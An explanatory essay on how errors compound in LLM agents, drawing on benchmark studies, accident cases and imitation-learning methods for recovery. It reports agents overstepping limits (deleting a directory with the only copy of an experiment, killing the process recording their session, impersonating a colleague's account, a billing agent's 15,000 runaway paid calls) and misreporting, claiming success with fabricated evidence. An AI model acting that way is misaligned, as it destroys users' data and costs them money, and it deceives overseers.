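A software agent is a language model that works through tools. It writes a command, another program runs it, and the output goes into the model's context before the next step. A wrong command stays in the context, like a wrong answer in a conversation. It may also have changed a file, a database or an account, and clearing the context doesn't reverse those changes.

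*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company. It had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and reported for the next 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name, so a new agent with an empty context would start with the same misnamed account.

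### How often agents recover

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 agent runs on three benchmarks in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. Most came from Terminal-Bench, where agents solve tasks by typing commands into a terminal, which the paper counts as computer use. SWE-bench, where agents fix reported bugs in real software, supplied 565 runs, and BixBench, where they analyse biological data, supplied 102. The average run length on each benchmark was between 10 and 33 steps, and the longest run had 200.

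Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run. They counted a decision as a mistake only if it changed something, was wrong given the evidence available at the time, and led away from a solution. Reading the wrong file would not count.

After a first mistake, the agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs. In 38.5% of runs, their written reasoning never acknowledged the mistake. When they did acknowledge it, an error message had usually prompted them. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught the mistake in only about one run in seven. In about 84% of the failed software and terminal runs, the last step looked correct on its own, so checking only the end of the run would not have revealed the failure.

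Rahman and colleagues describe the recovery and detection figures as directional, because they come from smaller samples than the rest of the study. The figures also leave out the 43% or so of failed runs in which the failure built up gradually and had no clear first mistake.

Agents correct many smaller mistakes. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) found 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs on websites and desktop applications. The agents resolved 725 of them without help, often within a few steps. One agent typed an airport code into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, then noticed and went back. The share of resolved errors ranged from a third for GPT-5 on websites to about two thirds for the best of three models on desktop tasks. This measure is more generous than the one Rahman and colleagues used, because an error counts as resolved even if the agent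 later fails the task.

### Root errors and cascade errors

Suppose an agent wrongly assumes that a software library is installed, and its next three commands fail because they need that library. The assumption is a root error, meaning a new mistake, and the failed commands are cascade errors, which follow from it. Rahman and colleagues had language models sort 6,967 mistakes this way.

Faulty actions, such as invalid or repeated commands, made up 45% of all mistakes but only 24% of first mistakes. Errors in reasoning and planning made up 35% of all mistakes and 46% of first mistakes. So faulty actions often result from an earlier misjudgment.

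Root errors fell from 58% of all errors in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. Some of this fall is unavoidable, because a cascade error can only follow an earlier error.

In research tasks, the root error is often an unsupported claim. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) annotated 2,790 runs in which agents searched for information and wrote an answer, and found that later steps often reused such claims as established fact. Errors didn't always ruin the answer, since 36.9% of the successful runs contained at least one.

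### How long a cluster of errors lasts

Rahman and colleagues used the labels on individual steps to measure how strongly errors cluster. They compared the chance of a wrong step after a correct one with the chance after a wrong one.

| Tasks | After a correct step | After a wrong step | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 3.0% | 40.4% | 13.7 times |
| Computer use | 5.3% | 58.1% | 10.9 times |

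An increase of 11 to 14 times sounds like an error rate that runs out of control, but a simple calculation gives a milder picture. Suppose the error rate is 5% after a correct step and 60% after a wrong one, and nothing else matters. If w is the long-run share of wrong steps, then

w = 0.05 × (1 − w) + 0.6 × w,

which gives w = 0.05 / 0.45, or about 11%. Each wrong step has a 60% chance of leading straight to another, so a cluster lasts 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 steps on average. In 100 steps, the agent makes about 11 wrong steps in four or five clusters. With a constant error rate of 5%, it would make five. The twelvefold jump therefore only slightly more than doubles the number of wrong steps, and that number grows in proportion to the length of the run, not with its square.

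At the measured rates, about 5% of steps in software engineering would be wrong, and these errors would come in clusters averaging 1.7 steps. In computer use, 11% of steps would be wrong, in clusters averaging 2.4.

The clusters are this short despite a recovery rate of only 30.5%, probably because the annotators judged each step on its own. An agent that has damaged a file can go back to writing sensible commands, and those steps count as correct even though the file is still damaged. The number of wrong steps is therefore a poor indicator of whether the task can still succeed.

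### Feedback from the environment

Programming agents recovered much more often than the others. In 76% of cases their reasoning did not identify the mistake, yet they solved the task 72% of the time. On terminal tasks, the agents usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19% of the tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback from tests, which expose errors and confirm repairs in software projects.

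This is plausible, but the two groups of tasks may also differ in difficulty, and the mix of models and supporting software differed between them. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) provides more controlled evidence because it kept the content of error messages fixed and changed only how they reached the model. Some messages reported a temporary fault, such as an unavailable server, where trying again may work. When such a message stayed in the tool's output, five of six small and medium-sized open models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of those five never did. Presenting errors differently improved recovery on one benchmark but had no measurable effect on another.

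Even an agent that receives useful feedback may fail to repair the error. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports on runs in which simulated hardware faults corrupted a model's output. Depending on the model, agents still completed the task in 3.3–25.9% of the runs where a fault had produced a malformed tool call. Some noticed that the intended change hadn't happened and issued a corrected call. Others compared their call with the format the tool required.

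### Solved tasks and lost data

Benchmarks usually check only whether the task is complete at the end. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) points out that an agent tidying a folder may pass such a check after silently overwriting files the user wanted to keep.

In one run that Rahman and colleagues examined, an agent trying to build a software project received the message "No space left on device". It deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark scored the run as solved. In another run scored as solved, the agent killed the process that was recording its session.

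Across all runs, the researchers found 65 unsafe actions. None was necessary for the task, three quarters were irreversible, and the agent acknowledged the risk in only 3% of cases. Many came late in long runs, when the agent was short of space or other resources.

Between 3 and 14 of the runs scored as solved included an irreversible, destructive action. The range is wide because the two language models that judged the actions often disagreed. Even 14 would be less than 1% of the runs in the study, but someone who looks only at the success rate would miss them.

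### Could hard tasks produce the same clusters?

Errors can cluster even if none of them causes another. Suppose 90% of runs are on easy tasks, with a 1% chance of error at every step, and 10% are on hard tasks, with a 50% chance. All runs have the same length, and earlier errors in a run don't affect later ones. A wrong step then most likely comes from a hard task, where the next step also has a 50% chance of being wrong. Across all runs, the error rate is 3.6% after a correct step and 42.5% after a wrong one. Differences in task difficulty alone can therefore produce a roughly twelvefold increase, close to the one measured in software engineering.

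Task difficulty does vary this much in practice. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that fixed one bug in nine of ten attempts and another bug in the same software project in only one of ten. Across the paper's datasets, programs that seemed good at predicting failure had mostly learned which tasks were hard. Early in a run, they could barely distinguish a failing attempt from a successful attempt at the same task.

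A fairer test therefore has to compare attempts by the same model at the same task. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) did this using a benchmark on which 22 models had each attempted 108 tasks three times. In 515 of the 2,286 complete sets of three attempts, the model succeeded at least once and failed at least once. For each task, Lee listed the tools used in most of the successful runs, leaving out runs by related models, and treated any other tool as off the usual path.

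Of all calls, 18.1% were off the path. A call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off the path if the previous call was too. Lee compared calls within the same run, so a hard task or a weak model can't explain this result.

A hard stretch within a task could still explain the increase. So could a harmless detour that takes several calls to an unusual tool, because being off the usual path isn't necessarily an error. Lee also acknowledges that something unmeasured about a run may affect both its path and its success. The increase is much smaller than the 11 to 14 times in the other study, though the two studies measure different things.

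Lee found no clear difference between successful and failed runs in the first half of each run. A gap appeared only about three quarters of the way through, which suggests gradual drift rather than one decisive early mistake. But Lee's measure records only the names of the tools, so it could miss an early mistake such as using the right tools in the wrong folder.

### The point of no return

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) looked at what agents did in 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench. Annotators read each run, starting from a language model's draft annotations, and marked the decisive error, which determined the failure but wasn't always the first. They also marked the *point of no return*, after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign that something was wrong.

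In the failed runs, the median decisive error came at step 7, the median point of no return at step 12 and the median first sign of trouble at step 16. Half of these runs lasted 27 steps or more, so many continued long after they were lost.

The median gap between the decisive error and the point of no return was one step. The medians themselves are five steps apart, but they can come from different runs. For example, suppose three runs have decisive errors at steps 2, 7 and 20 and points of no return at steps 12, 8 and 21. The medians are 7 and 12, but the gaps are 10, 1 and 1, so the median gap is 1. In 39% of the failed runs, the agent had no time to correct the decisive error, while in a fifth of them it had more than ten steps.

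In one run, GPT-5 had to enter a code repository and build a website there. At step 2, its command to change folders failed without printing anything. A successful command would also have printed nothing, and the agent went on as if it had worked. The annotators put the point of no return at step 6, when the agent began building the site in the wrong folder. The first sign of the mistake came at step 23, when the version-control program reported that the folder wasn't a repository.

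Moving the finished pages into the repository might still have saved this run. The point of no return describes what the agent did, and Zhao and colleagues stress that it doesn't prove recovery was impossible. The annotators also knew that all these runs had failed, which may have made some errors look more decisive than they were.

In 58% of the failed runs, the agent already had the information it needed to avoid the decisive error but ignored or misread it. A lack of knowledge or skill accounted for another 33%. One agent misread the message "sudo: not found", which means a program for running commands as an administrator is missing. It concluded that it lacked permission to create a folder, so it created the folder somewhere else.

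After the point of no return, few agents stopped.

| What the agent mostly did next | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped soon | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Tried to repair the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Ran checks that couldn't change the result | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claimed success with made-up evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

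Agents fabricated success in 26% of failed runs, including those where fabrication wasn't the main behaviour. In 84% of these cases, the fabrication began at or after the point of no return, so it was usually a response to failure rather than its cause.

### What successful runs had in common

Mistakes were also common in the 610 successful runs, and agents recovered from at least one error in 71% of them (about 433 runs). If every failed run contained an error, agents recovered in roughly 27% of all runs with errors, close to the 30.5% that Rahman and colleagues found. Both studies took many of their runs from the same earlier collection, CodeTracer, so the two figures are not fully independent.

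Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed attempts. Error signals appeared about equally often in successful runs (74%) and failed ones (72%), but agents acted on at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones.

This suggests that using feedback matters more than receiving it, but the comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. In failed runs, a response counted only if it came before the point of no return, and the first visible sign of the mistake often appeared after that point. Successful runs may also have had easier tasks or clearer error messages.

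Zhao and colleagues tested seven models from 2025, three closed (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5) and four open (Devstral 2, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3 Coder 480B and Kimi K2 Instruct). Success rates ranged from 19% to 45%, depending on the model and the software that connected it to the terminal. Newer models do much better. In tests by Rahman and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 81.8% of tasks at the first attempt on a later version of the benchmark. The step numbers and recovery rates from Zhao and colleagues may therefore be out of date, even if the kinds of error persist.

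### How far the evidence for amplification goes

Wang, Wen and colleagues reviewed this research in November 2026 and call it a "working hypothesis" that error rates rise after earlier errors. They think two results support a causal claim: Lee's comparison of repeated runs, and an experiment by Sinha and colleagues in which inserting wrong answers made later wrong answers more likely. They treat the other results, including those of Rahman and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues, as observational because nobody assigned the errors at random.

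That judgment seems fair, though perhaps a little generous to Lee, whose data are also observational. The experiment by Sinha and colleagues is stronger evidence, but it changed only a model's context, not files or accounts, and the effect disappeared in models that reasoned before answering. It is well established that agents' errors cluster and that serious ones often go unrepaired, but it is still unknown how much of the 11- to 14-fold increase comes from one error causing the next.

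Wang, Wen and colleagues traced errors through 95 failed runs, nearly all by teams of agents answering questions. The error that led to failure typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 68 runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only 7 of them. An agent or a checking tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Often the agents changed their next action but kept the false belief behind the problem, and the same problem returned.

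A language model did all the annotation, and no one checked its reliability. The sample also contains only failures, so it leaves out runs in which a correction worked. Some of the failures had little to do with the agents' earlier mistakes. In 26 of one system's 58 runs in the source data, a content filter cut off the model in charge, and in 25 of those the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

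Wang, Wen and colleagues use a small model with invented numbers to show how much repair matters. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of developing an error, and a run with an unrepaired error has a 5% chance of failing for good. If the agent never repairs errors, only about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. With a 25% chance of repair at each step, about 60% survive, because the agent fixes five out of six errors before they become fatal. Without repair, halving the rate of new errors would raise survival only to about 30%.

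Lee proposes an experiment that could measure the effect of drift directly. Researchers would copy a run, including all its files, once it had left the usual path. One copy would continue unchanged, while the other would get a hint or go back to the usual tools. Both copies would have the same model, task and history, so a difference in success rates over many pairs would show how much the correction helped.

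## Cascades documented in aircraft, cars and software

Researchers who study software agents can compare hundreds of attempts at the same task, while accident investigators usually have a single, unrepeatable event, which they often examine far more closely. Of the four cases below, only the oldest clearly goes through every stage of a cascade. In the other three, an ordinary design fault explains much or all of what happened.

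### An aircraft that turned sideways at Mach 5

The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force used for research at the edge of space. On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams reached 266,000 feet (81 kilometres) and more than five times the speed of sound in the third of the three X-15s (The Aviationist, 2017).

The trouble began during the climb, when an electrical disturbance spread from an onboard experiment to the guidance and control systems, according to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*. The X-15 became harder to control, and its nose slowly drifted away from the direction of flight. The air at that height is too thin to push the nose back into line or damage the aircraft, so the drift had no immediate consequences.

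Adams's main instrument made the drift easy to miss. One of its needles could show either roll or sideslip, which is the angle between the nose and the direction of flight. Adams had set it to roll for a task that required precise pointing. The accident board concluded that he had misinterpreted his display, probably by reading the needle as sideslip again. If so, his corrections turned the nose further off course. The control room had no display of the aircraft's heading, so the flight controller kept reassuring him.

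| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:33:05 | Adams takes direct control of the small thrusters that turn the aircraft in thin air |
| 10:33:25 | The flight controller tells him he is a little high but in "real good shape" |
| 10:33:39 | Adams reports that the aircraft seems "squirrelly" |
| 10:34:01 | Adams reports that he is in a spin |
| 10:34:30 | After three turns, the aircraft leaves the spin and enters an upside-down dive at 45 degrees |
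| 10:34:37 | The adaptive flight controller starts to oscillate |

*The X-15 3-65 Accident* puts the loss of control at 230,000 feet and close to Mach 5. Engineers knew little about spins at such speeds and had no recommended way to recover from one. The aircraft came out of its spin anyway, through some combination of Adams's flying and its natural stability. It was upside down but still high enough that Adams might have been able to roll upright and land.

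The X-15's adaptive controller then made things worse. A flight controller measures unwanted motion and moves the tail surfaces to counter it, and its *gain* is how strongly it reacts. The right gain changes a great deal during a flight because tail surfaces have little effect in thin air and a large effect in dense air. The X-15's controller adjusted its gain automatically, raising it until the controls began to tremble slightly and then lowering it a little.

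As a simplified example of a gain that stays too high, suppose each correction removes half of a deviation, so the deviation soon dies out. If the air becomes five times as dense and the gain stays the same, each correction is two and a half times the deviation. The aircraft is then unstable, because each correction leaves it one and a half times as far off on the other side.

As the aircraft dived into denser air, the gain needed to fall, but the controller was already oscillating, which kept it from lowering the gain. The nose pitched up and down more and more violently until aerodynamic forces broke the aircraft apart. The accelerations had incapacitated Adams, who died in the break-up or when the wreckage hit the ground.

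This accident had all the stages of a cascade. The first mistake, the uncorrected drift, led to a spin and then a dive that nobody had planned for. The controller's response in the dive was worse than no response, and the aircraft broke up. The controller had not learned from data, so strictly it had no training distribution. The nearest equivalent is the range of conditions in which engineers had tested it, which almost certainly didn't include an upside-down dive out of a hypersonic spin. NASA notes that the controller had worked well on earlier flights.

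The cascade involved the pilot, Adams, as well as the controller. His own corrections probably produced much of the drift, and the controller did not begin to oscillate until about a minute after he first reported a problem. NASA therefore describes the controller as a contributor to the accident rather than its cause.

Ordinary design faults also explain each step. Electrical noise from an experiment could reach the flight controls, one needle had two meanings, and the gain adjustment stopped working when it was most needed. The cascade explains why the last fault mattered on this flight. Without the spin, the aircraft would not have been in a steep dive with its controls already oscillating.

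The third X-15 was the only one with the adaptive controller and also the only one with the advanced displays, so comparing it with the other two doesn't isolate the controller's part in the accident. Simulation is more useful because engineers can rerun it with a different controller, though it can't show how Adams read his needle. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reproduced the circumstances of the accident with a full model of the aircraft's motion and a detailed model of the controller.

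### A robotaxi that pulled over after hitting a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman on a San Francisco street and threw her into the path of a robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), trapped underneath, before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries.

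Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Exponent found that the robotaxi had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the other car. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that the robotaxi could not have predicted the accident. The other car was one car length ahead when it hit the woman, and the robotaxi had slowed only slightly before hitting her too.

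The relevant mistake therefore came after the impact, when the software classified the collision as a side impact, according to the IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. The car was meant to respond to a side impact by pulling over to the outermost lane to clear the road. If the software had classified the collision correctly, the car would have made an emergency stop instead.

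Exponent identified three technical errors, according to Fox Business: the software did not detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's position. These errors may not have led to one another. One unusual event, a person landing directly in front of the car, could have caused the first two separately, and the third may have had nothing to do with her.

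The case fits the four stages reasonably well if the wrong classification counts as the first mistake. The car's software then represented the situation wrongly and lacked the position of the person beneath the car. Pulling over made her injuries worse, and the second stop ended the movement. But the collision was an external event, so only the dragging was self-induced.

A design fault explains the case about as well. The decision to pull over followed correctly from the wrong classification, and nothing required the software to establish where the pedestrian was before the car moved. Cruise treated it as this kind of fault in its recall. According to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars on 7 November 2023. Cruise said that after some collisions, such as one with a person low on the ground in front of the car, the software could make the car pull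 over when it should stay where it was.

A stricter rule about moving after a collision would fix the fault if the cause was a bad rule. If the case was a cascade, the car also needed to keep checking its first classification while it pulled over. Pulling over was meant to be the safe response, and any fallback can fail in the same way.

### Three cars in a closed section of freeway

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo robotaxis "entered an active construction closure" on US Route 101, according to a spokesperson quoted in Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). A video of a separate incident showed a Waymo car trying to get past a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them.

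On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after finding that they posed "an imminent hazard to public safety", as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The DMV based this finding on the cars' repeated entries into work zones. The order covers both passenger service and driverless testing, though Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026) notes that the cars may still use ordinary streets. The restriction remains until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

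Waymo then stopped freeway driving everywhere, although the order applied only in California. It had offered freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). This was Waymo's second halt to freeway rides that year.

The cars made a clear first mistake by driving into a closure. This put them in an unfamiliar state, because inside a work zone the painted lanes may lead nowhere and people may be standing on the road. Evidence for the third stage, in which that state leads to more mistakes, is missing. The DMV's finding concerns the entries themselves and doesn't depend on the cars having driven worse inside. Waymo says no collisions or injuries resulted.

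A car could take the same path into a lane closure with or without a cascade. It might pass the first cones by mistake and then follow the old lane markings deeper into the closure because they look like an ordinary lane, or it might miss all the cones for a single reason. To tell the two apart, investigators would need to know whether the software would have recognised the later cones if the car had approached them from an open lane.

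The three cars probably misread the closure for the same reason. If each car had an independent 1% chance of misreading a closure (an invented rate), three in a row would all misread it only once in a million times. It is far more likely that something about this closure caused an error in software that all three cars shared, so they count as roughly one piece of evidence, not three. The first car could also have made the closure look open to the cars behind it, which would be a cascade across the fleet, but the DMV's finding can be explained without that.

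This case is best understood as an external shift combined with a design fault, because the road changed and the software didn't handle the change. The regulator's order and the company's pause ended it, at least as a pattern.

Overall, Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance, according to comparisons the company publishes.

Those comparisons and the DMV's finding can both be right. A car that drives into a closure without hitting anyone doesn't add to the count of injury crashes, however dangerous its driving was. The comparisons are evidence that these cars don't constantly end up in disasters, but they provide little evidence about how the cars behave in the rare cases when a first mistake puts them in an unfamiliar situation.

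### Fifteen thousand calls about one corrupted value

The fourth case involves an AI agent at a global financial-services company. Churchill (2026) retells it in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, drawing on *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultants. The company had given the agent the job of resolving anomalies in its accounts, and the agent could both read and change the billing databases.

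The agent encountered a corrupted null, the marker a database uses for an empty field, and its tool for formatting the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record instead of stopping or asking a person. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 calls to paid services, which cost about $50,000, and disrupted live transactions. It stopped only after someone noticed.

That is more than four calls a second, at about $3.30 each. A spending report might have come too late, because Amazon's cloud service logs a call within minutes but takes about a day to show the call's cost in the billing data (InfoQ, 2026).

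The agent's loop may not have been a cascade, because a loop can run up a large bill without any compounding error. The incident seems to fit the stages, with continuing after the tool had failed as the first mistake, the corrupted record as the unfamiliar state, and the repeated repairs as the errors that made things worse. Suppose, however, that each repair attempt took ten calls and had an independent 1% chance of working. The chance that 1,500 attempts would all fail is then about 1 in 3.5 million. The attempts therefore probably had almost no chance of working from the start, either because the agent couldn't repair the record with its tools or because it kept trying the same thing.

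If nearly every attempt fails from the beginning, the error rate can hardly rise. The cost grows in proportion to time, as it would for any simple program that retries a failed operation without a limit. Churchill similarly argues that the agent kept trying because its builders had designed it to, and that nobody had told it when to stop. This design fault is enough to explain the bill.

The disrupted transactions are harder to explain this way, because they show that the agent was also changing things outside its context. If its changes damaged other records and it then tried to repair those too, the errors did compound. Churchill doesn't say whether this happened. The agent's context may also have filled up with failed attempts, and earlier experiments with small models found that this can make a language model more likely to repeat them. An investigator could test both ideas by checking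 in the agent's logs whether later calls concerned new records and whether the attempts became more alike.

Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, predicts a more serious version at companies that let agents respond first when their software fails. He thinks the agents will fix many problems but will eventually meet a fault they can't handle and make it worse by trying. Engineers would then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents had changed, possibly while the agents were still making changes. The accounting case supports this forecast only in part. The agent there did try to repair something it couldn't, but the original problem was one bad value, and stopping the agent ended the spending.

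### What incident reports cannot show

People investigated these cases because something had gone badly wrong, so the cases are useful for understanding how a cascade can happen, but not for estimating how often cascades occur.

Incident reports alone don't show how often a first mistake leads to failure, because runs that recover are rarely reported. Ten reported cascades in a year could come from systems that made 1,000 first mistakes and recovered from 990, or from systems that made 20 and recovered from half. The reports would look the same, although a first mistake led to failure 1% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second. Benchmark studies avoid this problem when they keep every run, which is how researchers could count the 725 errors that web and desktop agents fixed without help.

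Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* reviewed more than 7,200 publicly reported incidents and verified 344 cases in which AI agents had damaged a business between September 2023 and May 2026. No outside attacker was involved in 188 of them. Even a collection this large doesn't show how often agents cause damage, because the 344 cases are about 5% of the reports, not of agents or tasks. The count also doesn't separate damage caused by one bad command from damage caused by a long series of errors, in cases such as deleted databases and runaway spending. Cyera sells data-security products, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

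Even knowing the total number of flights does little to pin down the risk when accidents are rare. The fatal X-15 flight was that aircraft's 65th, giving it a record of one loss in 65 flights. If every flight had carried the same risk, that record would be statistically compatible with a true loss rate anywhere from about 1 in 2,600 to 1 in 12. Data from other aircraft can't easily narrow this range. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* describes the crash as the only flight accident to have killed a crew member aboard a vehicle with an adaptive flight controller.

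Press coverage also affects which failures people hear about, since striking failures get more attention than typical ones. Pogorelec (2026), in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, put the accounting agent in the headline of an article that is largely about attackers and how to stop them. Details can also change in news reports. Luu, who wrote notes on the report that the law firm Quinn Emanuel prepared for Cruise, looked at five news stories about the report and suspected that the writers of four had not read it.

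The company involved can also leave the most important part of an incident out of its account. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly because, it said, Cruise had not disclosed the dragging in a meeting on the morning after the accident. Cruise includes this charge in its own account of the suspension. If the dragging is left out, the accident looks like a collision that the robotaxi could hardly have avoided, rather than a cascade.

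The later investigation filled in much of this, but it was not independent of the company. Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but not General Motors'. He also notes that Cruise mentioned the dragging in a later written report to NHTSA, so the record differed by regulator and date. Exponent's technical analysis was published with redactions.

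Investigators also work backwards from a known outcome. In hindsight, the flight controller's "real good shape" message looks like a missed warning, but he had no heading display, and on most flights a similar message would have been true. If Adams had corrected the drift, the electrical disturbance might have been recorded only in a maintenance note.

The Waymo incidents are unusual because they led to a public order even though, according to the company, nobody was hurt, so they are closer to a record of near misses than the other cases are. But they still came to light because cars ended up where people were working or filming. A car that slowed at the first cone and returned to an open lane would probably have gone unnoticed.

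## Training systems to recover from their own errors

A cloned policy can learn to recover from errors only if its training data contains recoveries, and good experts rarely need to recover. In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found recoveries in only 3.68% of the recordings in DROID, a large collection of robot demonstrations. Collecting more clean demonstrations helps less and less. Even with more than 5,000 of them, the best specialised policies for putting a T-shirt on a hanger failed about one time in four.

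### Manufactured mistakes

Around 1990, a small neural network called ALVINN learned to steer a modified Chevrolet van from about five minutes of human driving. Pomerleau, in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, pointed out that a person who keeps to the middle of the road never shows the network how to get back there. Engineers first tried to solve this problem by creating artificial examples of this recovery.

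His solution was to use software to make 14 altered copies of each camera image, as if the van were up to 1.25 metres to one side and turned by up to six degrees. For each copy, the software also changed the steering angle so that the van would return to the point the driver had been steering towards. For the lane-keeping car, this would supply the view missing from its recordings, from 35 centimetres left of centre, with the instruction to steer right.

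NVIDIA's driving network used much the same idea with better equipment. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, mounted three cameras behind the windscreen, so the left and right cameras recorded what a car slightly off-centre would see. Software generated the views from positions in between, and each altered image was paired with a steering command that would bring the car back within two seconds. The software treated everything below the horizon as flat ground, which distorted cars, trees and buildings. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the network steered about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another.

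Neither of these papers compared the network with one trained without the altered images. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) made that comparison with a network trained on about 60 days of human driving. The network received a drawing of the road from above instead of camera images, so the researchers could redraw the scene for any position of the car. They pushed recorded paths up to half a metre off course and added a smooth curve back. Some of the new paths hit other cars or left the road, so they added penalties to teach the network to avoid this.

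The researchers then started the car off-centre, at different angles and speeds, in 20 simulated approaches to a bend. The plain cloned network never recovered. Networks trained with the altered paths recovered in at least the slower half of the approaches. The two networks that recovered every time were also trained with the penalties and with less weight on copying the driver. However, the plain network made smaller errors than the final one on held-back recordings of human driving, so testing on recordings alone would have favoured the network that drove worse in simulation.

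*DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) adds random noise to the expert's commands instead of altering the data, an approach Zhang and colleagues later used too. The expert has to correct the resulting drift, and the robot records the corrections. The method sets the noise to resemble the errors of a policy trained on earlier demonstrations, because the policy learns little from drift it would never cause.

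Four people used this method to train a Toyota robot to push clutter aside and reach a mustard bottle. With 40 demonstrations per policy, the robot succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 49% for plain cloning. With stronger noise, it succeeded only 72% of the time, perhaps because the noise made the robot harder for people to control.

### Letting the policy make its own mistakes

All of these methods require guessing where the policy will go wrong. DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), which is older than most of them, runs the policy instead of guessing. Ross and colleagues describe the simplest version as follows.

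1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy learns to copy the recorded actions.
2. The policy performs the task by itself, mistakes included.
3. The expert gives the right action for each state the policy reached.
4. A new policy learns from these labelled states together with all the earlier data.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a set number of rounds, and the engineers keep whichever policy does best in tests.

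If the lane-keeping car drifts 35 centimetres to the left in the first round, the second policy learns from images taken there, each labelled with the expert's steering angle. The second policy will make different mistakes and reach different states, so one round usually isn't enough.

Ross and colleagues also proved that, after enough rounds, at least one of DAgger's policies does worse than the expert by at most μTε plus a constant. Here ε is the lowest average error rate that any single policy of the chosen type could achieve on the states from all the rounds. As before, μ is small when mistakes are easy to repair.

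The proof treats each round as a new test, made up of the states that the round's policy reaches. Each policy is the one that would have done best on all the earlier tests. For suitable loss functions, policies chosen this way do almost as well on average, over many rounds, as the best single policy chosen in hindsight. At least one of them must be as good as the average, so its error rate on the states it reaches is close to ε.

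The guarantee requires a loss function with a single lowest point, which neural network training generally doesn't have. It is also weak if ε is large, and ε may be large because one policy has to handle both ordinary states and the unusual ones from early rounds.

DAgger can need far fewer rounds in practice than in theory, where the number required grows roughly in proportion to the length of the task. Ross and colleagues tested it on the racing game that Bagnell later used as an example, on a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off anywhere. The policy was a linear formula that turned a 25-by-19-pixel picture into a steering command. Extra laps by the expert had not helped the cloned policy because they were nearly all alike. With DAgger, each round added one lap of about 1,000 labelled pictures. The kart almost never fell off after five rounds and never did after 15.

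The second experiment used *Super Mario Bros.*, a game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles. The cloned policy often got Mario stuck against an obstacle because the expert always jumped from some distance away, so the recordings never showed what to do right next to one. With DAgger, Mario also got stuck in the early rounds, but the expert then labelled those states and later policies learned to jump free.

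### Who supplies the right action?

The expert in the Mario experiment was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, and it could label thousands of states. In *Interactive Imitation Learning*, Kakade and Sun describe a small car that learned to drive off-road at high speed. During training, the car carried expensive sensors and enough computing power to run a planner, which served as the expert. The policy learned to drive using only cheap sensors. An expert with better information than the policy can also be hard to copy, as Song and colleagues found with simulated walkers.

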